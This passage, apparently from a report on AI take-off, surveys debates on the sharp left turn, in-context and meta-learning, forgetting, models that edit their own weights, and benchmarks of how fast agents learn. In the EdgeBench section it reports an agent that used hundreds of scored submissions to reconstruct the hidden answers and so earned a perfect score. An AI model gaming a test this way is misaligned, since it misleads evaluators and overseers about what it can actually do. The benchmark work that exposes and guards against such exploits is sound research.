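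On the second question, Ngo doubts that researchers who had never seen an example of culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. AI researchers have made comparable mistakes. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, they dismissed neural networks, which later became the basis of the whole field. An overlooked idea can also become more powerful as computing gets cheaper, which makes the jump larger when someone finally tries it. Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it, so they may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the results carry over.

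A reader multiplied Ngo's two figures and got a 15 percent chance that both answers were yes, which would leave Christiano's reply with an 85 percent chance of failing. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast take-off. His post rebutted a rebuttal of one piece of evidence, and he thought an argument so far removed from the original claim shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

Another reader thought Ngo had paid too much attention to how clever the developers are, because even mediocre developers will make steady progress if they keep testing for usefulness. This argument is convincing for any ability that helps a little when it first appears, but less so for one that is useless or harmful until it is nearly complete, because developers who test for usefulness would reject the early versions.

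### Pope's explanation

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, takes a different approach. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human jump has a complete explanation, and that the explanation doesn't apply to AI. He begins with what happens in a generation of animals:

1. The animals learn throughout their lives, and together they go through many billions of steps of learning.
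2. They die, and everything they have learned is lost.
3. Because some left more offspring than others, the genes of the species change slightly.

The next generation starts from slightly changed genes and has to learn everything else again. Humans go through the same cycle, except that they pass on some of their knowledge.

Pope estimates how much difference this makes. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years. One person's brain then makes

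2 × 31,536,000 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates in the time that natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the culture permanently, culture still advances more than 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The estimate treats an update to a brain and an update to a species' genes as equally valuable, and Pope thinks that this understates the brain's advantage. Nobody knows how to compare the two, so the figure is best read as an argument that the gap was huge.

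According to Pope, this didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. Brains had been improving gradually, but that made little difference while each generation's learning was lost. Once people could keep some of it, an enormous amount of learning that would otherwise have been lost began to accumulate.

Pope argues that AI training has no such waste. The training procedure changes the model's weights at every step and keeps the changes. Developers don't run a learner for a billion steps, make one small adjustment to its design, then delete the learner and start again. Researchers have tried milder versions of this process, with an inner and an outer training loop. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer loop, but later work achieved about the same performance with almost none of the inner-loop computation.

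Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards the computation spent on earlier ones. Pope replies that each leading model uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the earlier computation would add little. For example, if every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models combined would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest one.

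Pope still thinks a fast take-off is possible and describes two ways it could happen. AI could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time it contributes more than people do. Or AI could deliberately seek out data that gives it useful new abilities. To improve at bioengineering, for instance, a system might run a very quick cycle of experiments and analysis and learn from the results.

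He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly start a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be narrower. He thinks human generality came from centuries of gathering knowledge about more and more subjects, so an AI would also need new data from each new field. Both processes already exist in weak forms, so researchers can experiment with them in advance.

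### Mowshowitz's reply

Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, and Zvi Mowshowitz answered it in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He argues that Pope's two routes closely resemble human culture. People learned how to teach other people, much as AI could work out how to train AI. They also produced books and lessons for the next generation, much as AI could find its own training data. If those activities caused the human jump, Pope needs a good reason to expect them to have a smaller effect in AI.

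Mowshowitz also argues that an AI's inner learning only has to be better than its outer training at the work that matters, not billions of times more powerful. Many copies of a human-level AI researcher, running at machine speed, could accelerate research by orders of magnitude even without a billionfold gap to exploit.

He places this in a series of ever shorter eras. Land animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years, *Homo sapiens* for hundreds of thousands, agriculture for thousands, industry for centuries and information technology for decades. A take-off lasting a few years would continue the series. The pattern is suggestive, but it is easy to choose eras in hindsight so that each is shorter than the last. Kokotajlo's stricter test of past world output excluded even the Industrial Revolution.

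The two also disagree about whether the sudden rise of human civilisation is evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, a sharp left turn would surely seem less likely, so the sudden rise must make it seem more likely. Pope answers that an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true. He thinks the conditions of human evolution would have produced the jump whether or not learning systems generally tend to take off.

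Suppose someone starts out 30 percent confident that such a tendency exists, and thinks it would have made the human jump certain. If the jump was equally certain without it, as Pope says, their confidence stays at 30 percent. If the chance without it was one half, their confidence rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 percent. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump that was bound to happen anyway is no evidence of the tendency. So the dispute depends on whether Pope's explanation is enough to make the jump inevitable.

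### Animals had culture too

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues that preserving a little learning isn't enough to start a take-off, since many species do it without having had one. Passing on some of what an animal has learned is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved. Young animals imitate their parents, and monkeys have many neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another monkey perform it.

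The evidence for animal culture is strong. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* lists traditions that have changed over time, including the songs of humpback whales and the tools of New Caledonian crows. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade the custom had developed into washing them in the sea between bites, possibly for the taste.

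Pope's own arithmetic implies that if an animal species preserved just one part in 100 million of what each generation learned, its culture would advance about 13 times as fast as its genes. Yet *The transition from animal to human culture* finds that animal traditions generally don't improve or become more complex, however long they last.

Stone tools raise the same problem within the human line. Hominins, our ancestors and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, made hand-axes for more than a million years, and Key suggests that effective social learning kept the technique stable. For most of that time, the number of steps in making tools hardly rose. Hominins could evidently pass on knowledge reliably long before their knowledge began to grow quickly.

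One reply is that speech carries far more information than imitation, and can explain why a technique works as well as how to perform it. This improves Pope's account by separating preserving knowledge from adding to it. A chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts from its mother and teaches its young the same method has preserved the skill without improving it. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* draws the same distinction between chimpanzees, which maintain simple traditions, and humans, who keep improving the ones they inherit.

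Accurate copying could explain why improvement started so late. If each generation adds 8 percent to the knowledge it inherits but passes on only 90 percent of the total, knowledge shrinks, because 1.08 × 0.90 is less than 1. If it passes on 95 percent, knowledge grows by 2.6 percent per generation and doubles in 27 generations. A small reduction in losses can turn stagnation into growth, as in the equation for an AI's own learning.

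A simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* has a similar threshold. If most of the population already learned from others, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85 percent accurate. Copying had to be almost perfect if most began by learning alone, which the researchers consider more realistic. They acknowledge their assumptions may exaggerate the effect. The species also has to get through a stage in which relying on others is a disadvantage, because there isn't yet much worth copying.

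That explanation is plausible, but Kulveit mentions several others, including fire, easier cooperation, symbolic language and an evolutionary race to understand and manipulate other people's minds. He also imagines a species that could always pass on plenty of information but lacked one idea that would make its members much more successful. Once somebody found it, progress would be sudden even though the capacity to pass on information hadn't changed. He thinks Pope can't rule out a similar discontinuity in AI as long as explanations like this remain possible.

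Kulveit doesn't conclude that evolution is good evidence for a sharp left turn, either. Most animals never took off, which counts against Pope's explanation but also against any general tendency for learners to outpace the process that made them. Natural selection has produced a vast number of learning species and, as far as anyone knows, only one with a civilisation. We would belong to that species even if a take-off were unlikely, so our history can show that one is possible but not that it is likely.

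### What an AI agent loses

Human history supports the claims that a slow outer process can create a much faster learner and that one kind of learner can become capable in a very wide range of fields, though the second took many people and many generations. It doesn't support the idea that ability rises sharply as soon as a good learner exists. Animals had been learning for a very long time before any of them began to accumulate knowledge, so the important change for take-off seems to be in how well learners retain what they learn. Byrnes, who expects AI eventually to learn autonomously, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that the evolution analogy isn't a great one and offers another in its place.

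Pope's claim that AI has no waste to recover is true of the training procedure, which stores its results in the weights. It is less true of an agent at work, such as the payments agent, which loses whatever it hasn't written down when its context ends. Kulveit makes the same observation about conversations with GPT-4. This loss resembles the one Pope describes in animals, where each generation learns, dies and leaves its successors to start again.

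The loss is probably much smaller than the one that culture removed. Suppose that 100,000 copies of a model work continuously for three months before a new version replaces them, and that each learns as much per day as a person would. Together they gain about 25,000 years of experience. If pretraining covered 10 trillion words or pieces of words, reading them at one per second would take about 317,000 years. On this crude measure, the copies' experience is less than a tenth of what pretraining had already supplied. Ten million copies would gain about eight times as much as pretraining supplied, which is substantial but far less than a billion times.

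Even these figures may overstate how much is lost, since thousands of copies will learn the same things. But the loss may matter more than its size indicates, because a day's work can reveal facts that no training text contains.

Closing the gap could nevertheless be quicker for AI than it was for humans. People have to teach each child separately, and every lesson introduces errors. A developer can copy an agent's notes or updated weights perfectly and send them to every other copy of the agent on the same day. Deciding what to keep is harder. An agent that saves a wrong conclusion may repeat the mistake for months, so a poor memory can be worse than none. Developers who test for usefulness at every stage might therefore leave persistent memory switched off, or tightly restricted, until it is reliable enough to help. The agent's usefulness could then rise quite suddenly when they turn it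 on, even though the memory had been improving gradually.

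## Do today's models learn while they work?

Present-day models do learn while they work, but they keep little of what they learn. A deployed system can store something new in three places, which differ in how quickly the learning takes effect and how long it lasts:

| Where the learning goes | What the system can pick up | What it takes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context or internal state | Which task to do, new facts, what has worked so far | A few examples or attempts | Until the context ends |
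| Saved notes | Whatever the system can express in text or code | Writing the note, then loading it at the right time | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Weights | Facts, skills and habits | Repeated examples, or a search for a useful change | Until later changes overwrite it |

### Fitting a line from a prompt

Suppose a user gives a model the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (−1, −3) and asks which number goes with 4. The second number in each pair is three times the first, so the answer is 12. If the next prompt uses a multiplier of 5, the same model can answer 20 with its weights unchanged. It works out the multiplier from the examples and stores it only in the temporary calculations for that prompt.

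Examples in a prompt sometimes only clarify the task, without teaching the model anything new. If a prompt lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then names Germany, the answer "Berlin" is already in the model's weights. The examples only make clear that the user wants a capital city. Much of what looks like fast learning is recognition of this kind, so it is limited by what the model learned in training.

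Researchers disagree about how models do real learning while they work. One theory is that they internally run a form of gradient descent, the method developers use in training to adjust a model's weights through small, repeated changes that reduce its error. A network that did this would be a clear example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that is itself an optimizer.

In the line problem, the rule is *y* = *wx* with *w* unknown. Start at *w* = 0 and at each step add

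0.25 × the average of *x*(*y* − *wx*) over the three examples.

The first step gives *w* = 1.5, so the prediction for 4 is 6. The next two steps give predictions of 9 and 10.5, and the remaining error halves each time. The first prediction can also be written without *w*:

(0.25/3) × [3(1 × 4) + 6(2 × 4) − 3(−1 × 4)] = 6.

This is a sum of the example answers, each multiplied by how strongly its *x* matches the 4 in the question. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, whose attention layers gather information from elsewhere in the context in much the same way. A simplified version, linear attention, can compute exactly this sum. It can also subtract the part already predicted from each example answer, leaving 1.5, 3 and −1.5, so the next layer can repeat the process. Each layer could therefore perform one step of gradient descent.

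Johannes von Oswald and colleagues tested in 2022 whether training produces such networks. They trained small transformers on line-fitting problems and compared how the networks and gradient descent responded to changes in the input. Networks with one layer of linear attention matched gradient descent. Networks with more layers did better than ordinary gradient descent and matched a modified version that first transforms the data and has an extra setting, which the researchers tuned. With softmax attention, the non-linear kind in most language models, the match was close but imperfect.

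The objection is that these results depend on everything being linear. One step of gradient descent on a linear problem is a simple linear calculation, so it isn't very surprising that a linear layer can learn it. The researchers also trained their networks specifically to fit lines, whereas developers train language models to predict text. It is also unclear how to express a question about Germany's capital as a line-fitting problem.

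Damai Dai and colleagues made the claim directly about GPT-style language models, but their evidence is weaker. They showed that the formula for attention can be rearranged to look like a gradient update, but this is possible whatever the attention layer is doing. They then compared in-context learning with a version of fine-tuning restricted to the same examples, in the same order, and to the same parts of the network, so some of the similarities they found were built into the comparison. The changes the two processes made to the model were more alike than random changes would be, but that might be true of any two changes that both improve its answers.

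There is good evidence that some very small transformers run gradient descent internally, but little evidence that large language models do. Large models may learn from their context by a different method, or by several methods.

### Training a network to learn

Language models acquired in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. In meta-learning, researchers train for it deliberately. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe two levels. The outer level finds general knowledge, φ, that is useful across a whole family of tasks. The inner level starts from φ and adapts to a single task *T* using a few examples or attempts, which gives adapted parameters θ′. The outer level looks for the φ that makes the average loss *after* adaptation as small as possible:

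minimise E[*L*(θ′(φ))] over tasks *T*.

For example, ten photographs each of cats and horses are too few to train a network from scratch to tell them apart. But a network trained to distinguish many other pairs of animals can already find the animal in a picture and compare its ears and nose, so a few photographs may be enough.

In a method called MAML, φ is a set of starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new task. In another method, RL², the weights stay fixed during the inner level, and the network learns by changing an internal state that it carries from one moment to the next. RL² is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, and a network trained this way could learn to play the slot machines described earlier.

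*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared this kind of learner with ordinary training on the same problems. In the first experiment, networks had to learn rules that turned two input numbers into two output numbers. An ordinary network trained on one fixed rule, while the meta-learner met a new rule in every episode of 20 examples and had to predict each answer from the earlier examples. After this outer training, its weights were frozen and it was given new rules. It learned them from roughly a thousandth as many examples as the ordinary network needed, not counting the examples used in the outer training.

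The ordinary network and the trained learner also learned in a different order. Each rule has stronger and weaker components, and the ordinary network learned the stronger ones first. It took about nine times as long to learn a component that was 50 times weaker, while the trained learner took only 5 percent longer. A second experiment, using curves made by adding five waves, showed the same effect. The ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, and the trained learner took 1.5 times as long. In both experiments, the trained learner followed the pattern expected of an ideal statistician who knew in advance what sort of problem they would face.

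For this reason, people can't predict how an inner learner will develop by imagining ordinary training sped up. A half-trained ordinary network has learned the main structure of a problem but not the details. If inner learners in larger systems behave like Rabinowitz's, they may have no such intermediate stage in which developers could see what is coming. Rabinowitz's problems were very simple, however, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for an agent learning a company's code.

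The trained learner did badly on problems unlike those in its training. When components were much stronger than in training, it failed to learn their full strength. A learner trained only on curves made of the three fastest waves completely ignored the two slower ones.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

A learner trained on a wide enough range of tasks would meet fewer surprises of this kind. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tried this on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Its agent, AdA, trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

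Each task has a goal, a landscape, some objects and rules for how the objects interact. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The simulation often hides part or all of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. During training, AdA had up to six trials at each task before the training program wiped its memory and gave it a new task.

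AdA used a transformer as its memory. The main single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard for it to learn from, so training favoured tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. Training took 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play at the simulation's full rate of 30 frames a second.

The team then froze AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks. On more than 80 percent of them, it scored higher when it had more trials. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to people. AdA and the people improved over a similar number of trials, and AdA usually improved at least as fast. Even 13 trials take less than nine minutes. In one task, AdA began by trying different combinations of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end. Once it found the right combination, it repeated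 that combination more efficiently in later trials.

The human players in the comparison complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so this may be another case of a fast learner failing outside its training range.

Larger networks and longer memories improved AdA's scores, especially when it had many trials to adapt. A bigger pool of training tasks also helped. Developers can therefore use more outer training to produce a better inner learner, as the argument for a fast take-off requires. But AdA lost everything it had learned when an episode ended, so it couldn't build on its gains in the next one.

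### Notes and longer contexts

Agents can keep some of what they learn in notes, as the payments agent did. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with fixed weights that learn from feedback during use and keep the lessons in a memory store. On 24 of the paper's test tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without a store and 22 with one. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. On two tasks, Sonnet succeeded once without the store and never with it. Even with the store, both models failed in most attempts.

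Developers could also make the context long enough that an agent rarely needs notes. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimistic version of this idea. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. If an AI could fit six months of work into its context, it might learn a job without changing its weights. Models learn far less from each example during training than people do, but a model is trained once and then used in billions of conversations, so on this view only learning within a conversation needs to be efficient.

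If an agent reads and writes a million tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, however, six months of work, or about 125 working days, would require a context of 125 million tokens. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Researchers have found designs that need less computation, but many of them compress the context and lose some of the details.

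A model may also fail to keep separate lessons apart in a long context. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context and translate them into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked when a model studied one language at a time. When it studied both in sequence, its performance dropped almost to the level it reached with pretraining alone.

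### Forgetting in the weights

Learning stored in a model's weights takes up no space in the context and remains available in every later conversation. But telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as the news site Transformer points out. If developers update the weights one lesson at a time, the updates damage the model's old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Human brains partly avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes more slowly.

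O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how much a model forgets. They taught small Qwen3 models 20 invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required the model to use each fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

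The result depended heavily on the training examples. When each lesson repeated a single statement of a fact, the model after twenty lessons correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts. When each lesson included 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 percent correctly. An unmodified model with the relevant fact in its prompt scored 91 percent, though under more lenient marking.

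Varied examples helped mainly by protecting what the model already knew. In another test, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the style of each part separately. The model's accuracy on the original fact was:

| Style of the ten later lessons | Original lesson repeated one statement | Original lesson used varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
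| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

How the model first learned the fact made little difference, but poor later lessons destroyed most of its ability to use that fact. A few bad lessons could therefore undo many good ones, so an agent that updated its own weights would have to teach itself well every time.

Some of the lost knowledge was still in the weights. When a model learns a fact, it assigns a higher probability to a sentence that states it. For facts the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer answer any questions about, typically 69 percent of that increase remained. Better training might recover some of what a model appears to have forgotten.

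Repeated updates can also make a network worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces forgetting and loss of plasticity to the same cause. Each update changes how the network responds to other examples, and over time these changes weaken the signals that later learning depends on. In the earlier equation for capability, forgetting raises the loss rate *f*, and loss of plasticity lowers *a*, the rate at which the system learns for itself.

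It is unclear whether larger models will forget less. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for updating models from feedback during use, cites a 2025 finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. But Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

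Researchers have had more success when another model prepares the training material. Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech, uses a language model to turn new events into artificial news articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035. Inc. Russia reports that the Gemma 3 model answered 79 percent of questions correctly after training with Synapse, compared with 54 percent for another method. The Synapse-trained model was sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which searching a database worked better. The researchers haven't yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

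### Memory at several speeds

Google researchers have tried to reduce forgetting by redesigning the network. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A transformer's attention responds to every new token, while its other main layers never change during use.

Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at speeds between these extremes. A block with interval *C* collects corrections over *C* tokens, then applies them all at once. Fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while slow blocks retain knowledge longer and can help restore what the fast ones have lost. Hope also has a module that learns to modify itself by generating its own targets and adjusting how much it learns from each piece of input.

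In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, the version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned the languages in sequence almost as well as ordinary in-context learning did with each one separately. Hope also did best in tests that involved sorting text into a growing number of categories. After fine-tuning, it still performed well on a memory test with 10 million tokens, though that is less than a tenth of the tokens in the six months of work imagined above.

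Hope's compressed memory was much worse than an ordinary transformer at finding exact details. When the task was to pick the right item from many similar ones in 16,000 tokens of text, Hope scored 14.8 percent and the transformer scored 61.4 percent. A version of Hope that kept standard attention scored 60.8 percent, so developers may be able to combine the two approaches. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the design works as well at the size of the leading systems. Gabe Goodhart said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results didn't solve the problem of forgetting but suggested that updating at several speeds could reduce it.

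Even slow blocks eventually run out of capacity. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds periods in which the model stops taking in new information. The model first activates some unused parameters and transfers recent knowledge into them, which protects the older weights. Then, in a stage called dreaming, it generates its own practice material and trains on it.

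Google published an account of this work on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that the model learned several new languages in sequence with almost no loss of the earlier ones. The model works within a fixed architecture and follows training rules set by people, although some people online described it as making itself smarter. It is still a step towards inner adaptation, because the system selects what to practise and keeps the result.

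### Models that edit their own weights

In a November 2026 experiment at MIT, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined a much smaller language model and directly changed 0.016 percent of its weights. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, the improvement came mostly from fixing a fault in which the small model repeated its reasoning and failed to finish its answers.

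Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) described an open model with 27 billion weights that edited itself. The model received its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems. It looked for the cause of its mistakes, changed some of the weights without using gradient descent, and ran itself again to test whether the change had helped. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. The model also repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself without seeing the original weights, restoring more than 80 percent of its original accuracy on a set of image tasks.

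The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes eight sessions of the mathematics experiment, in which the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, another added 4 points, and the third made no statistically significant difference. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

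This experiment shows that a model can make a lasting improvement to itself in a few hours on one graphics chip. A faster take-off would also require each improved model to find the next improvement, which the sessions didn't test. The results across model sizes suggest that stronger models will be better at it. If so, self-improvement could speed up as outer training produces more capable models.

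### Sharing between copies

Copying one agent's notes or weights to all the others is easy, but combining what many copies have learned is harder. Each copy would have to find the useful notes among everything the others had written. Two copies may also have changed the same weights in different ways, and if their lessons are applied one after another, the model again tends to forget the earlier ones. If 1,000 copies each learned 20 facts, the combined model would need 20,000 lessons. After only 20 lessons, O'Neill and colleagues' models could answer fewer than half the questions about earlier facts.

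Companies also have reasons not to change a released model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is that it loses its certification, not that it takes computing time. Customers rely on safety reviews and tests of one exact set of weights, and changing the weights puts those results in doubt. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. Goodhart is also concerned that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users, which would make it harder to keep secure and consistent.

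Some companies already train separate models on experience from their own work. The start-up Trajectory takes an open model, collects feedback from a customer's applications and automatically retrains the model on it. According to Inc. Russia, the legal AI company Harvey is a customer, and Trajectory's founders insist on human control of the process. A model retrained this way can retain what it learns from one firm's contracts, but those lessons don't automatically reach models at other firms.

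## How is the speed of adaptation measured, and what does it imply?

Agents that keep little of what they learn may still be getting faster at learning it. To find out, researchers first have to decide what counts as fast. One agent might improve quickly for an hour and then stop, while another needs very few attempts but thinks for a long time before each one. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that many studies show such properties only in graphs, without defining them, which makes it hard to compare results. Their survey separates several quantities:

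| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Adaptation speed | Improvement on a new task per step of learning |
| Sample efficiency | Improvement per example or trial, however many steps of learning the system needs to use it |
| Final level | Performance after the system has trained fully on the task |
| Out-of-distribution performance | How well the system learns and performs on tasks unlike those in its training |

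Suppose two agents each spend an hour looking for a fault in the payments company's refund code. One tries 200 changes, mostly at random, until something works. The other reads the code for most of the hour and makes a single change that works. Both took the same time, but the second agent was far more sample-efficient. That hardly matters in software, where trials are quick. If every trial were a six-month drug study, the second agent would finish decades earlier.

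For take-off, the most relevant measure is learning speed, meaning improvement per hour of interaction with a task.

### Learning over a working day

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents improve over half a day or more. A team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, assembled 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. The team estimates that the average task takes a human expert 57 hours.

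An agent gets at least 12 hours on each task. It works in a closed computing environment that contains the task materials and some tools for checking its work. When it submits a solution, a separate environment runs hidden tests and returns feedback, such as a score or a list of failed cases. The system also scores the unfinished work at regular intervals, without showing the agent the results, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

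The tests have to be hidden because an agent with hours of feedback can find ways to exploit it. In a trial version of a task on predicting fluid flow behind a cylinder, an agent made more than 400 submissions and used the reported errors to reconstruct the hidden answers. It then submitted a table of those answers and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. Judged by scores alone, the cheating agent would have looked like a much better learner. Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the affected tasks but acknowledge that their safeguards can't stop every trick of this kind.

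The study covers about 38,000 hours of interaction by five leading models of early and mid-2026. When the researchers averaged each model's best score so far across all 134 tasks, the result closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of the ceiling, and β controls how steeply it climbs. For example, with S_max = 60, t_mid = 2 hours and β = 0.8, an agent scores 30 after 2 hours and about 48 after 12. If a new model halves t_mid and nothing else changes, the scores become:

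| Hours worked | Score with t_mid = 2 | Score with t_mid = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 38 |
| 12 | 48 | 53 |
| 72 | 57 | 58 |

The new model reaches any given score in half the time, but after three days it is barely ahead, because both models' scores are approaching the same upper limit.

The curve explains at least 99.7 percent of the variation in each model's average score over 12 hours. Such a close fit is not very surprising, because a best-so-far score can only rise and many smooth curves would fit it. Three other S-shaped curves did almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for this one. When fitted to only the first six and a half hours, the curve predicted the rest with a typical error below one point, but scores rose little after that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, scored 48.1 after 6 hours and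 51.3 after 12.

### Smooth averages and uneven tasks

Progress on a single task was much less regular. One GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce a famous analysis of gravitational waves from colliding black holes. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Early on, it had difficulty recovering the signal from the data. Between the fourth and fifth hours, it identified its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation as the source of most of the remaining error. After it focused on those, its score on that part of the task rose from 64 to 89, the largest jump of the run.

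Averages hide such jumps. If an agent goes from 0 to 100 on one task all at once, the average over 134 tasks rises by only 0.75 points. When the jumps on different tasks come at different times, the average looks like steady progress. Zhu and colleagues found that the curve fitted better as they averaged over more tasks.

They also offer a theory of why the average takes this particular shape. They treat a task as a network of small pieces, each worth some of the score, in which solving one piece makes related pieces easier. A working program, for instance, makes it possible to test later improvements. If *x* is the fraction of the attainable score that the agent has already earned, progress depends both on the solved pieces, which help, and on the unsolved pieces, which are all that remain to be gained. This gives

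d*x*/d(ln t) = β*x*(1 − *x*),

which has the fitted curve as its solution. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left. The equation uses the logarithm of time because the theory assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required. In the example above, going from 2 hours to 4 adds about 8 points, but going from 4 to 6 adds only about 4.

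The smooth average doesn't confirm the theory, though the theory is plausible. An agent that made one lucky discovery per task could produce much the same curve without building on earlier work, provided the discoveries came at sufficiently varied times. Zhu and colleagues present their theory as one mechanism that would be sufficient to produce the curve, and they expect it to fail for tasks with serious bottlenecks. AI research might well be such a task. A smooth average over 134 tasks is therefore weak evidence that progress would also be smooth on the few tasks that matter most for take-off.

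### Is learning speed doubling every three months?

Zhu and colleagues compare models released at different times by their learning speed, which they define as the average gain in score over two hours. They measured it on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts were about equally good, averaging 6.9 points out of 100. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The researchers conclude that it doubles about every three months.

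These two figures don't quite match. An eightfold rise in 221 days is three doublings, or one about every two and a half months. Doubling every three months would have given only about a 5.4-fold rise. They differ because the eightfold figure compares two particular models, while the researchers got the three-month figure by fitting a line to the two fastest models at each release date. The fitted line is the better summary, though it covers less than eight months.

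This trend can't continue for long on the same tasks. A model that starts at about 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93. If its two-hour gain were 30 points, that gain could double once, to 60, but not twice. Researchers would then need harder tasks, and it is unclear how to compare gains on the new tasks with gains on the old ones.

It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to better learning. Comparing models with equal scores on their first attempts removes some of the advantage of a model that already knows more, but probably not all of it. Two students might both score 7 percent on a physics exam because they misunderstood the instructions, even if one knows far more physics. Once the instructions are explained, the student who knows more will improve much faster. An AI agent's first attempt at the gravitational-wave analysis might also fail for trivial reasons, and the agent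 would then seem to learn quickly because it already knew a lot about black holes.

GPT models used OpenAI's Codex harness and the others used Claude Code, so some of the differences between companies may come from the harness. Newer GPT models also submitted more often, which gave them more feedback per hour. But Zhu and colleagues found that later models also improved their best score with a larger fraction of their submissions, so more attempts don't fully explain the trend.

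The scores on all 134 tasks suggest that what a model brings to a task matters a lot:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain from hour 2 to hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
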